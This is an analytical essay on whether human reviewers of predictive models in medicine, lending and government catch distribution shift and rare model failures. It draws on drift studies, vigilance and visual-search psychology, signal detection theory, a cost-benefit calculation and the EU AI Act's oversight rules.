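# Whether human review protects against distribution shift and novel algorithmic failures

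## What distribution shift is and what a reviewer is asked to do

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. Hospitals, banks and courts use such models to estimate who will fall ill, default on a loan or reoffend. The model is often a decision aid, meaning that a person sees its output and makes or confirms the decision. Human review means checking the output with the power to change it before it takes effect. An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Experiments often find that reviewers make the model's output less accurate on average. Defenders of review answer that these averages include very few of the situations review is meant for, such as a pandemic, a corrupted data feed, a tampered input or a model that has failed without anyone noticing.

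### A risk score that stopped fitting its patients

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Every week, the US Veterans Health Administration calculates a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score for more than five million veterans in primary care. The score comes from a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs include age, diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and recent hospital use. The score ranks veterans from 0 to 99 by their chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and the agency uses it for case management and quality reporting. Analysts fitted the formula to records from 2016, and the agency began using it in January 2019.

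Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to each year's records from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with what happened to the veterans. The results changed little up to the 2018 scores, then shifted after COVID-19 arrived. Among veterans in the top tenth of the ranking, 18.3% were hospitalized or died for the 2016 scores and 14.3% for the 2020 scores, a difference of about 18,288 extra false alarms. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years.

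Fewer veterans were hospitalized or died (3.0%, down from 3.8%), and nineteen inputs had shifted, most of them measures of health care use, laboratory values and vital signs. Kolla and colleagues attribute the decline in performance to both changes, though their counts suggest that the drop in events contributed most. The score caught about 48% of the eventual cases in both years, but because it is a rank, it flags a tenth of all veterans however many are in danger.

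For a nurse working through the flagged list, 82 of every 100 flagged patients are false alarms at the old rate and 86 at the new rate. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the nurse would need to follow roughly 1,300 flagged patients in each period, each patient for 90 days, to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart.

### Three ways the data can change

Write x for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. The training data come from a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

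P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The standard classification, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out compactly, goes by which factor moves.

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. A hospital takes over some rural practices and its patients become older, but a patient of a given age and blood pressure runs the same risk as before.
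- Label shift: P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. In an outbreak more people have the disease, but the disease causes the same symptoms. The example comes from *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019).
- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes, in the strict definition while P(x) stays the same. A hospital starts treating patients earlier, so that people with the same vital signs now deteriorate less often.

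Label shift is easy to underrate because the disease itself hasn't changed. Suppose 80% of people with an illness have a fever, and 10% of people without it do. If 1% of patients have the illness, Bayes' rule gives a feverish patient a 7.5% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share to 10%, the chance is 47%. A model that learned the first figure now underestimates the chance by a factor of about six, even though the patients look the same as those it learned from.

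Covariate shift does harm when it moves patients into regions where the model had little training data and so does not approximate P(y|x) well. The extreme is an out-of-distribution case, a single input unlike those in the training data. A reviewer has at least some chance of noticing that such a patient is unusual. Concept drift offers no such cue, because the patient looks ordinary and only the correct answer has changed.

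Real events rarely fit just one category. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested a model of emergency admissions in Southampton on patients from before and during the first wave of COVID-19. Its performance dropped slightly, and they found it hard to say whether more patients were of the kinds the model already handled poorly or the relationship between inputs and admission had changed.

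### Four kinds of failure

The formulas classify failures by their mathematical form, but someone responsible for a deployed model also needs to know how a failure arises and where evidence of it appears.

Gradual drift can go on for years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but it had lost calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A reviewer can detect this only by comparing many predictions with their outcomes, because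 a patient with a predicted risk of 7.6% would probably survive even if the prediction were accurate.

Even then, the choice of statistic matters. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models. For the one that predicted transfers to intensive care, the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are right and lower when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78, so someone watching only the AUROC would have seen very little change in the first six months.

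A sudden shift begins at an identifiable time, such as when a new disease appears, hospitals merge, or a laboratory adopts a more sensitive blood test. A reviewer can sometimes tell that a single output looks wrong if they know something that is missing from the model's inputs. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) advise clinicians to take note when a prediction disagrees with their own judgement. Their example is a sepsis alert that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020. Over a long run of outputs, a reviewer would expect an abrupt change, perhaps in the number of alerts or the mix of inputs, but average accuracy may not reveal the shift. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran a chest X-ray classifier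 on images from a Canadian hospital group from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. The AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed, but a statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the shift after a delay.

Data and software errors change the records of patients but not the patients themselves. Finlayson and colleagues mention routine updates to records software that alter the definition of a variable on which a model depends. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* lists lost data connections as a concern separate from drift. A score computed without a blood result looks like any other score, but a reviewer can easily notice the error if the screen shows an empty field next to it. Over a long run, the error should be fairly easy to detect, since missing or late values accumulate from a particular date and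 can be counted without waiting for outcomes. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did.

Deliberate manipulation is different because someone is trying to hide it. An adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make a model err, and a competent attacker will choose an alteration that people tend to overlook. A handful of altered inputs among many thousands would also barely move any average, so a reviewer may find no sign of the attack in either individual cases or aggregate statistics. Milder forms of manipulation are hard to separate from ordinary shift. Finlayson and colleagues note that recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose when reimbursement favoured sepsis over other causes of death, which changed the inputs even if nobody was thinking about a model.

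### What reviewers do

"Human review" covers several different jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an operator may monitor individual outputs, while a specialist handles borderline cases and developers track the system's behaviour over time.

Approval of every case means that a person sees each output before it takes effect, as when a radiologist corrects a machine-written report. Review of flagged cases sends only some outputs to a person, typically those above a risk threshold or those in which the model has low confidence. This saves a lot of time, but the reviewer never sees the rest. CAN missed about half of the veterans who were later hospitalized or died, and a reviewer working from the flagged list would not have seen those cases.

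A periodic audit compares months of predictions with outcomes. It comes too late to change the decisions it examines, but it is the form of review suited to a drift like EuroSCORE's. Kolla and colleagues want regular audits for clinical risk models, similar to the monitoring US regulators require for drugs already on the market. An audit of accuracy must wait for the label delay to pass, which is the time between a prediction and when its true outcome is known. In Kopanitsa's systems, this delay was shortest for intensive-care transfers, at one to three days, and longest for confirmed diagnoses, at two to eight weeks.

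In these arrangements, a reviewer may have to notice that a particular output is wrong, notice that the model has changed, and act on either problem. Acting can mean overriding the output, reporting the problem or switching the model off. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish monitoring from intervention. In their account, monitoring requires that the relevant information reach the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires authority, skill, willingness and an option that is workable at the time.

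Reviewers can correct a model's individual errors without noticing that the model has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students a decision aid for classifying heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and made it worse in steps. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so participants had to override the aid to be right. Their correction rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that they put right, was 58%. Yet afterwards only 12.5% of them reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

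A reviewer can also know that a model has drifted without knowing which outputs are wrong. The EuroSCORE figures prove that the model had drifted, but they don't show which patients' estimates were wrong. Someone who has seen both the wrong output and the broken model may still have little power to act. A ward doctor can ignore an alert, but at Michigan it took the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI to turn the alerts off.

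### Two yardsticks

Schlicker and colleagues define success in two ways. Under the first, people with the model must do better than the model alone. Under the second, they must at least match their unaided performance, meaning how well the same people do on the same cases without the model. A result can meet one definition and fail the other. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The model alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the model 69%. This meets only the second definition, because people improved with the model's help but were still less accurate than the model alone. When the task was identifying birds, the model alone again scored 73%, people alone 81% and the two together 90%, which meets both definitions.

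The hotel reviews are closer to the average. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. The better of the two is a stricter standard than the AI alone. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and an almost entirely new set of studies. It puts the gain over people alone at 0.53 and the shortfall against the better of the two at 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

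A failing model is easy to outperform. In the heart-sound experiment, the decision aid was right 90% of the time in the first block and participants using it were right 81% of the time, so review lowered accuracy. Once the aid's reliability fell to 60% and below, participants using it outperformed it in every block, which means review improved on the model alone. But in those same blocks they were less accurate than participants working unaided, so they would have done better without the aid. For rare failures, unaided performance is therefore a harder standard than the model's own performance, and anyone who defends review has to show that reviewers meet it.

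In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This gives some reason to hope that review helps when a model breaks on new data, since people can then outperform it. But in the heart-sound experiment, participants did worse with the failing model than without it, even though they outperformed it on their own.

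## The case that human review guards against rare failures

The argument for keeping people in place for unusual cases goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist better known for arguing that formulas usually predict better than people do. In the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl imagined a formula that predicts quite reliably whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one. A person can make the prediction without such data, because everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get around.

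Adding a term for broken legs to the formula would fix only that case. A burst pipe or a sick child would also keep the professor at home, as would countless other events. Each is too rare for a statistician to estimate its effect, but together they may be fairly common. Defenders of human review extend this reasoning from single cases to whole populations. They argue that a pandemic or a corrupted data feed is like a broken leg, except that it affects thousands of patients at once.

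### How often the exceptions are real

Meehl wrote in 1957 that clinicians could overrule a formula when the contrary fact was as clear as a broken leg, but should otherwise do so very seldom. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl pointed out that it is easy to test whether overruling helps, by giving clinicians both the data and the formula's answer and letting them overrule it. In the few studies that had done this, clinicians would have been more accurate had they always followed the formula. They saw too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. The three psychologists thought that clinicians who overruled the formula more sparingly might be more accurate than the formula, but nobody had tested this properly.

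In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted 136 studies that compared human judgement with a formula on the same people. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the humans were clearly better in 8. In most of the studies, the humans had all the information the formula used and more, so they had the chance to spot a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. They had an interview, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about each student's life, while the formula had only an aptitude score and a high-school record. The counsellors matched the formula for women and did worse than it for men.

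This is awkward for anyone who thinks that extra information generally makes people better predictors. The defence of review needs a narrower claim, and Grove and Meehl leave room for one. They were answering clinicians who refused to use a formula because it came from a different clinic. They replied that if a formula beats clinicians by 20% in several places, losing 10% in a new clinic won't cancel its lead. But they limited this to cases where nobody has a positive reason to think the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones, and many hospitals had such a reason in April 2020.

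### What accuracy studies leave out

Most experiments on decision aids draw their cases from conditions much like those the model was built for. If one case in a hundred is shifted, a random sample of 200 cases will contain two shifted cases on average, and about 13% of such samples will contain none. Two cases are too few to show how reviewers handle shift, and they barely affect the average result. Shifted cases also tend to occur in clusters, so an experiment using records from an ordinary month would include no pandemic patients, however many records it sampled.

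So a defender can accept the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and still hold that review is worth having. Gaube and colleagues give this position a clearer form by listing three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
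- Error detection: a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: the person and the system together outperform either alone.

Experiments that measure average accuracy mostly test synergy, not whether reviewers catch rare failures. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast would also do badly on a test of average accuracy, but people keep it because it can warn them of a fire. The comparison supports human review only if reviewers do catch rare failures, and Gaube and colleagues concede that oversight "can fail easily". They add that a badly designed arrangement gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

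### Information the model lacks

The best direct evidence that professionals have useful information an AI lacks comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both the predictions and the history. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the image, because privacy law and logistics make histories hard to obtain for training. The researchers scored each reading against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

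Access to the history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to that standard. Their judgements also contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Among cases that the AI rated as similarly likely to have the disease, radiologists working without it still gave higher probabilities to those where the disease was present. The AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its predictions with theirs reached 0.88.

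The radiologists did not achieve that gain themselves. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates towards it but left their average accuracy unchanged. The predictions helped when the radiologists were unsure and hurt when they were confident that a disease was absent. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though both readings came from the same X-ray. The experiment therefore supports the premise that people have information the model lacks, but gives some reason to doubt that they will use it well once they have seen the model's output. It also measured the value of the history on ordinary patients, so its value in a crisis is an extrapolation.

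An example shows why the doctor's evidence should be independent of the model's. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a doctor treats when its probability passes 50%, and a positive sign multiplies the odds of disease by 100. One sign raises the probability to about 9%, which is too low to treat. Two independent signs, one from the model and one from the bedside, raise it to about 91%. But if the doctor's sign repeats the model's, the probability is still about 9%, and a doctor who counts the sign twice will treat a patient who probably doesn't have the disease.

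Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into a general model. They define the value v of a source of information as the most it could reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. What an AI adds for a person is then v(both) − v(person). Turned round, the same formula gives what a reviewer adds to a model:

value added by the reviewer = v(both) − v(model)

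When conditions change, v(model) drops. If the reviewer's own information keeps its value, the difference grows, which is the most exact form of the defenders' claim. But the formula gives only an upper limit. Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for how people combine the two sources, and in their model the penalty depends on overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. Even people who double-count gain from seeing the AI when overlap is low, but they do better without it when overlap is high. The defence is therefore most plausible where the reviewer can see the patient or phone the applicant, and least plausible where the reviewer looks at the same data that went into the model.

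### Errors that differ

Reviewers can also help without any extra information if they make different mistakes from the model. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a reviewer working alone is correct 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 ordinary cases, they would disagree on 26 on average, and the model would be right in 18 of those. A reviewer who overrode the model whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%.

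Now suppose a shift cuts the model's accuracy to 50% and leaves the reviewer's at 80%. They disagree on 50 cases in 100, and the reviewer is right in 40 of them. Overriding the model whenever they disagree lowered accuracy by ten points before the shift, but now raises it by thirty. The number of disagreements has also nearly doubled, which might alert an attentive reviewer that something has changed.

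This argument depends on reviewers staying accurate when conditions change. Grove and Meehl doubted that they would, since a clinician's habits of judgement, which they call the "subjective equation", also come from past patients and may fit new ones as badly as a formula does. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, no doctor had treated it before. The defenders' best answer is the broken-leg case, in which people can use general knowledge of how the world works to reason about an event they have never met, and a fitted formula can't. That seems right for a broken leg but is less obvious for a new virus, because doctors also had to learn its effects from data, although they could at least know that it had arrived.

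### The claim in medicine

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that reported the Michigan sepsis alert, Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had been good evidence of sepsis, but during the pandemic many patients had fevers for another reason. A doctor on the ward could know this without looking at any statistics about the alert.

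The letter lists fourteen sources of shift and what frontline clinicians should do about each. They should speak up when a scanner is replaced, when a new template appears in the records software, when visitors from another country arrive in numbers, or when a medical society redefines a disease. Some of the examples would be hard to anticipate when building a model, such as surgeons' ink marks on the skin, which affect the accuracy of programs that classify skin lesions, or a celebrity's diagnosis, which can send people with few or no symptoms to be tested.

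Most of these jobs require clinicians to notice changes in their surroundings, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong output. A nurse who knows that the laboratory has changed its test can report the change before looking at any predictions. This makes the case for review considerably stronger, because hospital staff do learn of such changes early, but the case also depends on someone receiving their warnings. Finlayson and colleagues pair alert clinicians with a governance committee that monitors the models and makes it easy to report concerns, and they don't suggest that either would be enough alone. They also ask clinicians to flag models that systematically overpredict or underpredict risk, which is much harder to do from a few dozen patients. The letter offers recommendations but no data on how often clinicians notice any of these problems.

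Outside medicine, defenders can point to child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were less likely to follow a risk score when a software fault had made it wrong.

### The claim in European law

The European Union's AI Act writes the same expectation into law for high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers monitor them and so detect and deal with malfunctions and "unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

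The article's stated aim for human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Gaube and colleagues interpret this as a duty to address risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. This rationale for oversight as a backstop does not depend on reviewers improving accuracy in routine cases.

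The drafters anticipated automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, and the article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of this responsibility on providers and does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. Someone with forty seconds per case will probably rely on the machine even if they understand the danger. The article also demands effective oversight without setting a level of performance that counts as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment would be needed to find out whether overseers press a stop button in time,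 because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

These requirements do not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Old, unmodified models are the most likely to have drifted, and those run by private companies may therefore remain exempt for years.

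### An insurance calculation

If review is a kind of insurance, one can ask whether it is worth the premium. The calculation needs five quantities:

- q is the share of cases that are shifted.
- c is the accuracy that review costs on ordinary cases.
- e is the extra error the model makes on shifted cases.
- r is the share of that extra error that reviewers remove.
- k is the cost of an error on a shifted case relative to one on an ordinary case.

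Review does (1 − q)·c of harm on ordinary cases and q·e·r·k of good on shifted ones. It pays when

q·e·r·k > (1 − q)·c

Suppose that 1% of cases are shifted, that review lowers accuracy on the rest by one percentage point, and that the model's error rate is 40 percentage points higher on shifted cases. In 10,000 cases, reviewers add 99 errors among the 9,900 ordinary ones, and the model makes 40 extra errors among the 100 shifted ones. Removing all 40 would not make up for the 99 added errors unless an error on a shifted case did at least about 2.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If it did ten times as much harm, reviewers would need to remove about 10 of the 40 to break even.

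The result is very sensitive to how rare the failures are. With c and e as before, the smallest r at which review breaks even is:

| Share of cases shifted (q) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | impossible | impossible | 50% |
| 1% | impossible | 25% | 5% |
| 5% | 48% | 5% | 1% |

Defenders of human review tend to stress that these failures are rare, which explains why the experiments miss them, but rarity also reduces the benefit of review. At a rate of one case in a thousand, review can't be worthwhile unless errors under distribution shift are at least 25 times as harmful as ordinary ones. That may be true of a missed outbreak or a large fraud, but it is less likely for a misjudged loan application, which does roughly the same damage in an unusual year as in a normal one.

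The accuracy lost to human review, c, may also be well above one point. In the heart-sound experiment, when the aid was working well, people using it were nine points less accurate than the aid alone. With c at nine points and q at 1%, r·k must exceed 22. A reviewer who almost never overrides the algorithm loses almost no accuracy, so even a small r is enough. But c and r probably rise and fall together, since someone who has approved the last thousand outputs unchanged may well approve the next one too. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists spent 2.8 minutes on each patient, or about 465 hours for 10,000 patients.

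r is not the same as the correction rate. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of the 100 shifted cases, 40 more than it would normally be. Reviewers fix 10 of the 50 errors and spoil 5 correct outputs. Their correction rate is 20%, but they have removed a net 5 errors out of the 40 extra, so r is 12.5%. Reviewers who spoil more outputs than they fix have a negative r, which no value of k can offset.

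Reviewers can also raise r without correcting any single output. If a shift lasts 50 days and their complaints lead a hospital to switch the model off after 10, the hospital avoids 80% of the extra errors, provided that cases arrive evenly and staff then do as well on their own as the model did before the shift. This is probably the most favourable case for review, because one person can protect thousands of later patients, but only if they notice that the model has changed and someone with authority listens.

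Of the five quantities, only r requires watching what reviewers do when a model fails, and the evidence from degraded decision aids, the pandemic and manipulated inputs bears mainly on it. Ordinary accuracy experiments provide estimates of c, past records give a rough idea of q and e, and k depends on how much the errors harm the people they affect.

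## The case that reviewers will miss rare failures

Sceptics think that reviewers will remove little of a broken model's extra error because failures are rare. When a model usually works, reviewers see months of good outputs, which give them little reason to look closely and little practice at the underlying task. In the insurance calculation, r (the share of extra error that reviewers remove) would therefore tend to be small when q (the share of shifted cases) is small. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider operators unreliable, then rely on those operators to take over when the automation fails.

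### Checking a model that predicts better than its checker

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, applied Bainbridge's point to government. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of algorithms in government decisions. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that research supports none of these approaches.

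An agency can satisfy a rule that only requires human involvement by having someone click through the outputs. Letting reviewers override the algorithm gives them real power, but they often use it badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. "Meaningful" oversight usually requires the reviewer to understand the model, but in some experiments Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong outputs more.

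Green argues that reviewers' skills don't match the job. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the staff to judge whether its predictions are good, which is harder than making them. Green adds that oversight rules also do harm, because they make a bad algorithm look safe and leave junior staff to take the blame. After a false match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

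Most of this evidence concerns algorithms that are working normally. The mismatch argument weakens when a model breaks, because staff may then predict better than it does. Green also mentions the Allegheny County child-welfare staff as a favourable case. To extend the argument to rare failures, sceptics need evidence that people miss errors they can recognise, and there is a good deal of it in experimental psychology.

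### Waiting for one failure

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

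*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well with both kinds of automation.

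A silently broken model is more like the automation in Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), which failed just once in a 30-minute session. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time in a flight simulation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. They were also worse at catching it than at catching engine faults when no automation was handling the engines. A group with a simple watching task showed the same decline over time, but people who only monitored the engines caught the failure equally well early and late.

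That exception suggests that a reviewer with an absorbing task and nothing else to do can stay alert, at least for half an hour, but few doctors work that way. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe, and call for designs that help them stay alert. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely errs, and so miss its few mistakes.

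### Rare targets in plain view

People also miss rare things that are right in front of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

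Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) replicated the finding that people often miss rare targets, but the effect almost disappeared when people could correct their answers. Twenty people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
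|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the people recorded as missing a tool had seen it, but had already pressed the key for "no". Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may do less harm in slower work such as radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

Later research is less reassuring. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and describes it as stubborn. The cause is still disputed. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues measured how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause. Letting reviewers correct their last answer should help a great deal if they miss targets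 through haste, but much less if their minds were elsewhere when the target appeared.

The result most relevant to the broken-leg argument comes from a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Of the 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rarest items resemble Meehl's exceptions, which are each very rare but fairly common as a group.

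### A careful reviewer who misses nine errors in ten

Signal detection theory shows that a diligent reviewer would behave in much the same way as a careless one. Suppose x is how wrong an output looks to the reviewer. For correct outputs, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong outputs, the mean is d′ and the standard deviation is still 1. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is how far apart right and wrong outputs look on average. The reviewer overrides an output whenever x exceeds a threshold λ.

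Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should override when an output is more likely wrong than right. By Bayes' rule the two are equally likely when

exp(d′x − d′²/2) × p/(1 − p) = 1

and solving for x gives the best threshold:

λ = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

Suppose d′ = 2. If half the outputs are wrong, the logarithm is zero and λ = 1. The reviewer catches the 84% of errors with x above 1 and overrides 16% of correct outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, λ rises to about 3.3, and the reviewer catches about 10% of errors and overrides 0.05% of correct outputs.

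The reviewer is equally attentive and equally able to tell right from wrong in both cases. In 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, a reviewer who kept the old threshold would catch 84 errors but spoil about 1,570 correct answers. With the new threshold, the reviewer catches ten errors and spoils five correct answers. That leaves 95 mistakes (90 missed errors and five spoiled answers), compared with 100 without review, so even the best possible reviewer of this kind barely helps.

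Fleck and Mitroff's averages fit this account well. Among people who couldn't correct their answers, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06% as tools became rarer, while misses rose from 10% to 31%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at all three levels of tool frequency. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages from ten people, but it suggests that they could tell a tool from a toy equally well throughout and needed stronger evidence to report a tool when tools were rare.

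Minimising total mistakes is the wrong aim if a missed error does more harm than a needless override. If a miss is K times as costly, the threshold becomes

λ = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(pK))/d′

With d′ = 2 and 1% of outputs wrong, the results for 10,000 outputs are roughly:

| Cost of a miss relative to a needless override (K) | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs overridden, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
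| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 160 |
| 50 | 74 | 890 |
| 99 | 84 | 1,570 |

A reviewer can therefore catch most rare errors, but only by overriding many correct outputs, which the organisation has to tolerate. The organisation may also struggle to get reviewers to give missed errors and mistaken overrides the right weight. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

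At work, incentives may even discourage reviewers from overriding an AI tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Overriding the tool requires extra documentation and a justification for skipping the biopsy, and the doctor may be liable if the tool was right. These burdens fall on the doctor, while most of the harm from an unnecessary biopsy falls on the patient. This raises the doctor's threshold for overriding the tool, whatever K would be for the patient.

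### Less effort and less practice

In the example, d′ stayed at 2 however rare errors became, but in practice a reviewer's sensitivity probably depends on how long they look. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, each corrected error takes 25 minutes of checking. At 1% it takes about four hours, and at 0.1% about 42 hours. A busy reviewer would sensibly use that time for something else and only glance at the outputs, including on the day the model fails.

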